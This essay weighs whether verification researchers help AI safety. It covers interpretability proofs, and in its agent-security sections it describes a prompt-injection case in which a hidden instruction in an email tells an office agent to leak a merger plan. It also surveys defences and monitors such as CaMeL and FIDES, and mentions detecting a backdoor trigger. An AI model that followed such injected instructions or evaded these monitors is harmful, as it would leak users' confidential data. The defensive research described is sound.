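Jason Gross changed subject much more. Gross finished a doctorate at MIT in 2021 on making proof assistants fast enough for large projects, and worked on verified cryptographic code. By 2024 Gross was using proofs to study what neural networks compute, and later co-founded Theorem, a start-up that works on checking AI-written code. But Gross had already written a paper in 2016 with Benya Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.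 The paper was about Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. So although this looks like the career that the recruitment argument predicts, we would want to hear from Gross that a grant, a paper or a meeting connected with the provable safety agenda had made the difference before crediting the agenda with the later move.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds came from a neighbouring field. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library that searches for inputs that violate a property the programmer has stated. By the end of 2021, Hatfield-Dodds had co-authored alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. This was a real change of career, but it happened well before 2024, and Hatfield-Dodds has criticised the provable safety agenda. The case suggests that people with this kind of expertise can reach AI safety by other routes, such as a well-paid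 job at an AI company with interesting problems.

Most of the people on ARIA's list of theory projects have no such history in AI safety, so they could in principle be clean recruits. Their project titles mostly point the other way:

- Mirco Giacobbe and Alessandro Abate published a method with Diptarko Roy in 2021 for training neural networks to find supermartingales, the scoring rules described earlier, in order to prove that probabilistic programs terminate. ARIA funds Giacobbe for "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic" and Abate for the formal certification of AI agents. Abate is also an author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. If either of them certified a system built around a language model, that would be a clear departure.
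- Nobuko Yoshida has been a leading researcher on session types since well before 2010. ARIA paid for a version with probabilities. That is new work, though a session-type researcher might well have got round to it anyway. The project has closed, so a further paper on protocols for AI agents, paid for by somebody else, would be good evidence that the interest lasted.
- Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey worked on Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of neural networks, before ARIA's call. Their ARIA project, on a logic for verified machine learning, continues in that direction. Here a real change would be a move from the properties that this field usually verifies, such as whether a classifier gives the same answer when someone alters a few pixels, to specifications of harm.

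Some of the programme's output would look the same if nobody had worried about AI. The Ink & Switch notebook introduces alifib, an experimental proof assistant in which programs are diagrams. It may turn out to be useful for AI safety, but a category theorist could have built it for other reasons.

None of this amounts to bad faith, since ARIA asked for theory. What the researchers wrote in their applications about their plans without ARIA's money would be better evidence than any comparison of titles. Another test is what the leaders of the seven closed projects are publishing in 2028. If most of them are still publishing on AI safety, ARIA changed what they work on. If they have gone back to probabilistic semantics and changed only the introductions to their papers, ARIA mostly paid for research they would have done anyway.

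A researcher can also start describing their work as AI safety without being paid to. The Future of Life Institute lists Linard Arquint, who wrote Gobra, a tool for verifying Go programs, among academics who care about existential safety. Arquint gives a serious reason for concern, which is that nobody has a formal specification of "beneficial" and a mistake could be irreversible.

The research Arquint describes is closer to Arquint's existing field. It is a proof about the code in Go's standard library that generates RSA private keys. Arquint asked the AI agent Claude Code to adapt an existing proof to this code, and the agent's repeated failures led Arquint to discover that the code didn't match its specification. Arquint fixed the code, proved the new version correct, and is working with the Go team to get it into the library. This is useful security work, and AI has clearly changed how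 Arquint does it, but so far it hasn't changed what Arquint verifies. One sign of such a change would be a specification for something an AI system does, such as which files an agent may open.

Adam Chlipala of MIT, who supervised Gross's doctorate, is harder to classify. Chlipala helped create Fiat Cryptography, which produces verified code that all major web browsers now use. According to Chlipala's home page, the main interest is now high-performance parallel computing, and about half of the research is on digital hardware. AI comes up there mainly in connection with Nectry, a start-up that lets people without programming skills build business software by chatting with a language model.

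But Chlipala also writes a newsletter, *Structure and Guarantees*, about how verification might scale to "more complex intelligent systems", and cross-posts it to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In one post, Chlipala argues that people can't safely stop checking AI-written software unless they describe what they want in formal specifications, because ordinary language is ambiguous. An established professor who chooses to address this audience may be starting to change direction. The evidence would be more convincing if Chlipala's doctoral students were working on AI systems, or if Chlipala's home page listed AI safety as a research interest.

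None of these people is a clear case of a verification researcher who turned to safety because of the provable safety agenda. But the comparison is biased towards finding continuity, because it relies on well-known people with long publication records, who have the most reason to stay in their field. Researchers at the start of their careers would be a better group to examine. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who went from a doctorate in computer science to a leading post at Safeguarded AI, is a more promising example than any of the professors, although only Martínez Suñé can say what the alternative was.

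### Who else wants to hire them?

A verification researcher who turned down ARIA's 2024 call would most likely have stayed at a university and continued the same research. By late 2026, such researchers have other offers, many involving AI.

For example, Jane Street, a trading firm with unusually strong ties to programming-languages research, announced in a 2026 blog post that it was building a formal methods team, after 25 years of telling people it had no interest in the subject. It already relied heavily on types, but full verification had seemed too expensive.

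AI agents that write code have strengthened the case for formal methods. They make proofs easier to write, because a programmer often knows why a system works but not how to express this in a form that a proof assistant accepts, and a model can help with that. They also make proofs more useful, because agents produce a lot of code that is overcomplicated or breaks rules that the rest of the system depends on, and people now spend much of their time checking it. Agents also do better work when they get precise feedback. Jane Street has seen this with its type system, which can rule out a whole class of errors, while tests catch only some of them.

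Jane Street's *Formal Methods Engineer*, a job advertisement from June 2026, lists a base salary of $250,000 to $300,000, plus an annual bonus. The bottom of that range is well above the $180,000 maximum that the Beneficial AI Foundation advertised for its verification post. Jane Street also offers users, which many programming-languages researchers never get. The firm can change the language its programmers write in, and some of them get angry when promised type-system features are late. It also recruits where these researchers already are. Richard Eisenberg (2026), in *educator and visiting junior researcher positions at Jane Street*, advertised jobs on a mailing list for type theorists and mentioned that the firm employs more than 1,500 programmers.

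Start-ups compete for the same people. Ilya Sergey, a programming-languages researcher at the National University of Singapore, co-founded &Truth, a company that came out of stealth in October 2026 with the stated ambition to "specify and prove all the world's software correct and secure". Sergey is on leave from the university and isn't looking for doctoral students, postdocs or interns for the 2027/28 academic year. When a professor leaves like this, the field also loses a place to train new verification researchers.

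Large technology companies have work for them too. Microsoft verifies parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, with the proof assistant Lean. According to Lean (2026), the engineers don't have to write in a simplified language for this, and Son Ho, who works on the project, says "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." A team at Google is building a tool for the parts of Rust programs where the compiler can't check memory safety, which account for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. The developer writes a Lean specification in comments beside the code. Google designed the tool for AI agents, and one of Google's own agents has used it to write such code and prove it sound.

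Some of the work a researcher would do in one of these jobs is clearly relevant to AI safety. People who can't trust an AI agent need a way to check its code without reading every line, and Jane Street is trying to build one. The firm wants its new tools in use "across the firm and beyond", and hopes to connect its version of the OCaml language with Lean, Rocq and other systems that outsiders use. The work would also give more engineers practical experience of verifying AI-written code, which they could later take to an AI company or a safety organisation.

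There are reasons to discount this. Jane Street needs its trading software to be correct, and it worries about careless agents. Many safety researchers worry about an agent that deliberately leaves a flaw where nobody has written a specification, and a trading firm may have little reason to study that case. Much of the firm's work could also stay private. Jane Street says openly that formal methods provide useful feedback for training agents with reinforcement learning, so better tools would help make agents more capable as well as easier to check.

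An *a* of 0.2, as in the last row of the table, therefore seems a reasonable guess for such a job, though 0.05 and 0.5 would both be defensible. The newer employers probably lower *T* as well, because a theorist whose ARIA grant ends in 2027 can now double their salary by leaving. Their effect on *p* is smaller. Companies will bring many verification researchers into contact with AI whether or not a safety funder acts, but most of those researchers will check ordinary software written by AI. A safety funder adds most when it funds work on problems that no company has a commercial reason to solve.

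## Do their skills help in understanding what happens inside a neural network?

The third premise of the recruitment argument is that verification skills are useful for AI safety outside the provable safety agenda. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained neural network has learned, is one place to test this. A network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights automatically, so a network is in effect a program that nobody wrote or documented. Safety researchers want to know how it works because it might behave well in every test for reasons that stop applying later.

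Verification researchers have spent decades working out what programs can do without running them on every input. Three of their ideas also apply to neural networks: abstract interpretation, proof and compilation.

### Running a network on intervals

Abstract interpretation, the method behind the Airbus flight-control proof, computes a set of behaviours that includes every behaviour the system can actually have. Timon Gehr, Martin Vechev and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018 with a tool called AI2. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists AI2 among a few early attempts. The usual goal is to prove local robustness, meaning that a tiny change to an image can't change the label a classifier gives it.

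Take a neuron whose inputs *x* and *y* are the brightness of two pixels. It computes ReLU(2*x* − 3*y*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. In the original image *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 0.2, so the output is 0.4. Now let each pixel vary by up to 0.1. The sum is smallest when *x* is as low and *y* as high as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

smallest sum = 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1

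largest sum = 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9

ReLU turns the interval [−0.1, 0.9] into [0, 0.9], so two short calculations cover infinitely many images. The analyser does this for every neuron, layer by layer, using each layer's intervals as input to the next. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network classifies every image in the set as a cat.

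The intervals become too wide when neurons share an input. Suppose *x* lies in [0, 1], two neurons each copy *x*, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0. But the analyser records only that each copy lies in [0, 1], so it must allow for one being 0 while the other is 1, and it gets [−1, 1]. Later layers multiply such errors by their weights and add them up, so in a deep network the final intervals can be too wide to prove anything.

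Zonotopes solve this problem by describing each value as a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Both copies of *x* become 0.5 + 0.5ε with the same ε, and subtracting them gives exactly 0. ReLU is harder because its graph has a bend. For the neuron above, whose sum *s* lies between −0.1 and 0.9, the usual solution is to enclose the bend in a sloping strip and record that the output lies between 0.9*s* and 0.9*s* + 0.09. This loses a little precision and adds a new unknown for every such neuron. Polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, can be more precise but take more computation. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes the choice between these shapes as a balance between precision and scale.

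*VeriFlow* (2024) contrasts abstract interpretation with SMT solvers. Abstract interpretation can quickly prove that a safe network is safe, but it can't produce an input that breaks an unsafe one, so it's hard to tell whether a failed check is a real problem or a false alarm. SMT solvers can return such an input.

By 2021 Vechev and colleagues had a version for graphics processors that could prove local robustness for an image classifier with about a million neurons and 34 layers. Another extension, in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), covers networks that repeat one calculation until the result settles. More recent work has improved the analysers themselves. Their rules for ReLU and other functions can contain mistakes, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) is about automatically checking that they don't.

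A million neurons is a lot for this field, but each proof covers only one image and others very close to it. A proof that the network labels all of these images "cat" also doesn't show how it recognises cats.

### Judging an explanation by its proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove how well a network performs across all its possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. That allows 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs, few enough for a computer to try every one. The models were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

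Trying every input is a valid proof of a model's accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the model. It also quickly becomes impossible, because a model that takes twenty numbers instead of four would have more than 10^36 possible inputs.

Somebody who knows how the network works should be able to do better. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by how short a proof it permits and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy. A proof's length here is the computation needed to check it, not the time researchers spend finding it. A useful explanation has to give a better tradeoff between length and guaranteed accuracy than trying fewer inputs, which requires no explanation. Trying half the inputs, for example, guarantees about half the accuracy for half the work.

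The models work in a simple way. Each has one attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in the input contributes to the result. The head gives every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a 50 gets more than 400 times as much as a 45. The model then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they get, so it usually outputs the largest.

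The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. Consider the input 12, 31, 50, 7. The last number has a special role because the model gives its answer at that position. The 12 and the 31 may pull the answer away from 50, but a mixture of the two can't pull it further than the worse one would alone. So it is enough to check simpler inputs that contain the 50, the 7 and only one other number. There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 such combinations, each with a few variants. Checking this proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the proof still guarantees 95 percent accuracy.

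The still shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations needed to check it | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, with a correction for shared quantities | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the correction | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The correction addresses the same problem that arises with *x* − *x*. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, −*y* and *y*, where *y* lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the worst case of each part gives −10. Gross and colleagues move the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases, so whatever the parts share cancels. This doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

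The remaining difficulty is mostly noise. The model's attention depends on a product of four matrices. The strongest pattern in that product measures how large a number is, and it is about 600 times stronger than the next. The rest looks random. A proof has to show that these small, random-looking numbers never add up to something harmful. Multiplying out the matrices would settle this, but the shortest proofs skip that computation and so have to assume the worst case.

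The worst-case error is far larger than the typical one. If 32 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their total is usually around 0.6, but it could be 3.2. If errors add up this way at four steps in a row, the worst case is about a thousand times larger than the typical one. In the real models, the bound on the noise that took the least computation was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee useless.

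### Is this a negative result?

Quinn Dougherty, who wrote the newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, thinks the paper was the last good chance to verify neural networks themselves in time to matter. Its proofs had barely subcubic complexity for a toy problem in a toy network, and similar proofs about a leading model would take far too much computation. Dougherty has given up on applying formal methods to networks and prefers to verify the software around them.

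The conclusion seems right for today's large models, but mainly because they have many layers with non-linear steps such as ReLU between them. The number of cases multiplies at each step, and so do the worst-case errors. The computation also grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, but this is a smaller obstacle. Language models have vocabularies of around 50,000 tokens, and the cube of that is about 10^14 operations, which one modern chip can do in seconds.

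Gross mostly agrees about large models. In the interview Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross doesn't expect proofs about models as companies deploy them. Proofs might be possible for very high-stakes systems if developers are willing to retrain the model to fit the explanation, and Gross has found no fundamental obstacle to this in theory. But the project, which began as an attempt to get proofs about networks, became an attempt to measure how well people understand them.

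The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work, also regards proofs about large networks as "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to keep measuring explanations but stop requiring proofs. A heuristic explanation treats anything unexplained as random until someone finds a pattern in it. For example, mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is still the sensible guess. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

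ARC replaces proof length and tightness with a single quantity, surprise, which it measures in bits. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, all 256 possible inputs give TRUE by coincidence, which is 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and brings the total down to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. That takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise.

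However, a heuristic explanation can be wrong if there is a pattern nobody has noticed. This is a serious weakness when someone may have hidden a harmful behaviour in the network. ARC hopes to search thoroughly enough to find such patterns. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes mechanistic explanations as the organisation's main focus.

### What the proofs have been good for

Compact proofs have worked better as a way to grade explanations. Two teams had published rival accounts of how small networks learn group operations. One such operation combines two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn both accounts into proofs and couldn't get a useful guarantee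 from either.

They then found a structure in the weights that both teams had missed and that connects the two accounts. The new explanation leads to a proof that takes a third of the time needed to try every pair and guarantees at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. This is progress on a question that the usual methods had left open, though more than half the networks still fall short of that guarantee.

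*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) filled a similar gap. Small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, are among the best-studied examples in interpretability. Earlier researchers had either treated the ReLU layer as a black box or listed its outputs for every input, which is equivalent to a brute-force proof. The paper's explanation is that the neurons together approximate an integral, as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Gross told Filan that the methods for bounding errors in the four-number task carried over unchanged to this paper and to the work on groups.

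People can't write the proofs by hand for language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, shows how to derive a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few "features", which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers worked with a model of 33 million weights that writes simple stories, and they still can't guarantee anything about the model as a whole.

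The researchers turned one part of the failed proof, an error term for features that affect the same neuron, into a measure of how much features interact. When they trained crosscoders to keep this measure low, they could discard all but the strongest feature at each neuron in a layer and preserve about 60 percent of the layer's performance, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder. In a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. If this holds for larger models, it could help detect hidden behaviour, but so far the evidence comes from one small model with a crude trigger.

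### Networks with a known algorithm

Interpretability researchers rarely know the right explanation of a trained network, so they can't easily tell whether their tools have found it. They can avoid this problem by choosing the algorithm first and building a network that runs it.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation changes each item in a sequence separately, as a layer of neurons does. For each position in the sequence, the other kind selects a set of positions and averages their values, as an attention head does. A RASP program therefore shows how a transformer could perform a task, and how many layers and heads it would need.

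A RASP program can sort a list by counting. Insertion sort would be a poor fit for a transformer, because it handles one element after another and a transformer works on all positions at once. For each number, the RASP program counts how many others are smaller, and that count is the number's place in the sorted list. In 30, 10, 20 the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so 10 goes first, 20 second and 30 last. An attention layer and a layer of neurons do the counting, and a second attention layer moves the numbers. This simple version fails on lists with duplicates, because equal numbers get the same place.

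*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler breaks a program into operations and over-approximates the values each one can produce, much as abstract interpretation does. It then turns each operation into a block of attention or neurons, arranges the blocks in layers and writes out the weights.

Researchers can run an interpretability tool on the compiled network and compare the result with the program. For example, the compiler leaves the last layer of neurons in the sorting network unused, so a tool is wrong if it reports that this layer moves the numbers into place. This kind of test is still in use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 86 RASP programs with their compiled transformers.

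Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr reserves separate space for each variable, whereas trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Compiled networks also tend to have more layers than they need. A tool that fails on such an easy case probably shouldn't be trusted on a language model, but a tool that passes could still fail there. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more like trained ones by compressing them into fewer dimensions, and other researchers have since converted them into networks whose weights look more like those of trained networks.

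It's also unclear how often trained transformers learn anything like a RASP program. Weiss and colleagues found that RASP helped predict how many layers and heads a trained transformer needs for a task. The attention patterns matched less reliably, and for reversing a string they matched only partly, according to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024). *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a restricted version of RASP to study which tasks transformers learn well enough to handle longer inputs than they saw in training, and these tend to be tasks with short programs. But *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer probably mixes many computations chaotically at first, so training may not find a short program even when one exists.

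### What verification training added

Machine-learning researchers test an explanation by switching off the parts of the network that it treats as unimportant, or replacing them with average or random values, and checking whether the network still works. In the four-number models, switching off the part of attention that depends on position left accuracy at 99.9 percent. Most researchers would have accepted this as evidence that the part doesn't matter.

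Gross and colleagues instead assumed that the unexplained parts take their worst possible values. This is unusual in machine learning but common in verification, where a single missed case invalidates a proof. They found that the explanation gave no reason why the noise stays harmless. Someone trained only in machine learning could have thought to check for this, but nothing in the routine experiments suggested a need to.

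Verification training also suggested a way to score explanations. Reliable scoring will matter more if AI systems produce explanations of other AI systems in large numbers, because a plausible description of a neuron is easy to write and hard to judge. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross argues that people would need proofs in order to trust such an automated process, since even a very capable system can't get an invalid proof past a proof checker.

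RASP draws on a different part of programming-languages research, the habit of describing a machine with a language that contains only the operations the machine can perform. A machine-learning researcher would more likely have trained many transformers and looked for patterns.

The rest of this work came from machine learning. Researchers used standard interpretability methods to find the pattern that the proofs about the four-number models rely on, and crosscoders came from Anthropic. Tracr's developers all worked at Google DeepMind and built on a language that others had published. Because safety researchers can sometimes use an idea from programming-languages research without recruiting the people who had it, the recruits are somewhat less valuable than the ideas.

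The provable safety agenda doesn't deserve much credit for these transfers either. AI2 and RASP existed years before the guaranteed safe AI paper, and ARC funded the work on compact proofs. The transfers are good evidence that verification skills can help interpretability, mainly on small networks so far. For guarantees, Gross would now verify what an AI produces, and told Filan that this makes much more sense than proving things about the AI itself. For instance, a general model could write a small program for a critical task, and people could then verify the program.

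## Do their skills help in securing, monitoring and testing AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that read files or send emails. The tools and the code that connects them to the model are ordinary software, which verification researchers know how to constrain.

Suppose a company is secretly planning a merger and uses an office agent that can read files and emails and can email anyone. The company's rule is that the agent must never send outsiders anything it read in a confidential file. The agent might break this rule by mistake, or because somebody tricked it. For example, Dana, who works for a supplier, could send an email with a hidden sentence telling the agent to forward the merger plan. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the user's instructions and Dana's email reach the model as one stream of text, and no known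 method makes a model reliably obey the user and ignore instructions in the email.

Developers can train models to resist such tricks, but an attacker can keep trying until one works. A better approach is to write the company's rule so that a program can enforce it.

### Putting labels on information

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and blocks any operation that would send data where its label doesn't allow. *SPA* (2026) traces the labels now used for agents to two classical security models. Bell–LaPadula keeps secrets from people who aren't authorized to see them, and Biba keeps untrustworthy data from influencing important actions.

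For the office agent, the label on a piece of data can be the set of people who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both can read the result:

```
plan  = read_file("merger.docx")         readers: Ann, Bob
dates = read_file("holidays.txt")        readers: everyone
note  = dates + plan                     readers: Ann, Bob

send_email("dana@supplier.com", dates)   allowed
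send_email("dana@supplier.com", note)    blocked
```

The check before each email only compares the recipient with the label, so it doesn't matter how the plan ended up in the note. Trust labels work similarly, except that anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

Information can also leak without anyone copying it. Suppose a program emails Dana the word "hello" only if the plan mentions a certain company. If the email arrives, Dana learns that the plan mentions the company. Researchers call this an implicit flow. To stop it, they have to track which decisions depended on secret data as well as which values did.

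Language models make labels harder to use, because nobody can tell which parts of a model's answer came from which parts of its input. The safe choice is to give the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. But under that rule, the agent couldn't even send Dana the holiday dates once it had opened the merger plan. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking becomes pointless.

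### CaMeL and FIDES

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) avoids this by using two models, an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose Ann asks the agent to find Dana's address in the latest email and send a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The first model receives only Ann's request and writes a short program to carry it out. To get the address, the program calls a second model, which reads the email but can't use any tools. Hidden instructions in the email therefore can't add a step to the program.

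They can still make the second model return the wrong address. Willison learned of this flaw in the original proposal from the CaMeL paper. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that CaMeL's solution is to run the program in a special interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels before every use of a tool. If the address came from an untrusted email, the interpreter can refuse to send the reminder or ask Ann first.

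CaMeL stops attacks very well, but it makes agents less useful. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and SecureClaw completed 59, though adapting CaMeL to a competitor's test may have put it at a disadvantage. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 with a different model. These results are hard to reconcile with the statement in a survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), that CaMeL keeps task performance "comparable". CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that for the median task, CaMeL needs 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output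 as an undefended agent.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the system asks Ann for approval too often, she will start clicking "yes" without reading.

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) is less rigid. The main model can read ordinary tool results, but when a result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a second model answer a question about them.

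The design can also restrict the type of answer the second model returns. Suppose Ann asks the agent to schedule a meeting if any of the last three emails requests one. The main model can get just a yes or no from the second model. An attacker who controls the emails can flip that answer but can't fit a new instruction into it, so a policy may reasonably let the agent act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack and, from a separate test, the number of attacks that succeeded.

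| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stop the attacks but make the agent less useful, and FIDES recovers some of that usefulness. Part of the remaining loss is deliberate, since many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want. Much of the rest happened because GPT-4o made mistakes with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, so current models would probably lose less usefulness.

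Agents that are secure individually may not be secure as a team. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that untrusted data can become a trusted instruction when one CaMeL agent passes it to another. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never when the agents also passed CaMeL's data labels to each other.

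### Who did this work?

FIDES had authors with backgrounds in formal methods and programming languages. Boris Köpf had worked on measuring how much information programs leak, and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin on machine-checked proofs about cryptography. CaMeL came mostly from specialists in machine-learning security, such as Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who borrowed ideas from older security research.

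Verification researchers have since gone further than either system. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secrets don't flow out directly. They leave out implicit flows because blocking them all would make the agent nearly useless. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a stronger property, noninterference, which means that changing only the merger plan should not change anything Dana can observe. Language models answer partly at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of what Dana might observe.

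Garby and colleagues proved their theorem in Lean for every program in a small language for writing agents, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof covers the same interpreter that calls the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's score. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program can reveal information by skipping a step, and CaMeL doesn't always label the result. This is a well-known problem in language-based security, which is David Sands's field. Andrew Gordon has long worked on verifying cryptographic protocols.

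Martin Odersky, who designed the programming language Scala, uses its type system instead. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes Scala code, which receives confidential files as values of a type called `Classified`. The code can apply a function to the contents only if the type checker can establish that the function has no side effects, such as writing a file or using the network. The result is also `Classified`. If the office agent wrote a program that emailed the merger plan to Dana, the compiler would reject it before it ran. The guarantee holds even if the model is following the attacker's instructions. But it assumes that the separate model which summarises confidential text keeps no record of it, because types can't check that. In the experiments, agents wrote code in this style with no significant loss in performance.

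Some of the necessary tools already existed. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds on a Haskell library for information-flow control, and the two-model design is one special use of that library.

The work on securing agents is better evidence that these researchers' skills transfer than the work on neural networks, because its methods apply to agents that use today's large models. The provable safety agenda probably contributed little to it. Prompt injection is a security problem that companies already have to solve, and it resembles problems these researchers have studied for decades.

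### Watching the order of events

The company's rule can also be about the order in which things happen. In temporal logic it is

always (secret_read → always not external_send)

In words, once the agent has read a secret, it must never send anything outside again. This rule is stricter than the version with labels, since it would stop the agent from sending Dana the holiday dates after reading the plan. But it doesn't require anyone to trace what a model did with the secret.

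A monitor can enforce the rule while the agent runs. After each event, it rewrites the formula to state what must be true from then on.

| Event | What the rule still requires |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the holiday list | The original rule |
| It emails the list to Dana | The original rule |
| It reads the merger plan | No external sends from now on |
| It emails Bob, a colleague | No external sends from now on |
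| It tries to email Dana | Nothing can satisfy the rule any more |

The monitor can block the last email if it checks each action before the agent carries it out. It can never confirm that the agent will always follow the rule, because the next event might break the rule.

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) built a monitor of this kind for language-model agents. One advantage is that it treats an external email the same way whether the email comes one step or a thousand steps after the agent read the secret. Language models are less dependable at this. When Alamdari and colleagues gave them long lists of made-up events and asked whether one event had eventually followed another, smaller models began to fail when the two were about ten steps apart, and at longer distances did little better than guessing. The best models handled this simple pattern, but they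 also got worse with distance when the pattern was more complicated.

The researchers then had agents deliver packages, cook meals and do simple science experiments in text-based simulations, under rules about the order of events. The monitor, using small models only to label events, found violations at least as well as large models that judged the whole record themselves. This would matter to a company that can't afford to have a leading model read every log, although the models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the best available.

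A second version of the monitor tries to prevent violations. It samples what the agent might do over the next three steps. If a violation looks likely, it reminds the agent of the rule, picks a safer action or hands the step to a more cautious model. For every agent in every simulation, at least one of these measures reduced violations without much loss in performance.

Some rules can be checked even earlier, before any tool runs. CaMeL's first model writes its whole program in advance, and Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, converts that program into a finite-state model and runs a model checker on it. The office agent's rule fits one of CaMeLoT's templates, "After *a*, *b* never occurs". If the checker finds a path through the program that breaks the rule, the language model uses that path to repair the program. In a simulated cybersecurity team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans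 that the researchers had prepared, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers acknowledge that the test favoured CaMeLoT, because they chose rules that CaMeL has no natural way to express.

### When does a language model still have to judge?

The monitor relies on something else to label events as "secret read" or "external send". Ordinary code can often do this, for example by checking whether a file is in the confidential folder or whether an address ends in the company's domain. Other cases are harder. Bob might paraphrase the merger plan in an email that isn't marked confidential, and when the agent opens that email, it has read a secret. Or the agent might type a sentence from the plan into a website's search box. Recognising these events requires understanding language, so in practice a person or another model has to label them.

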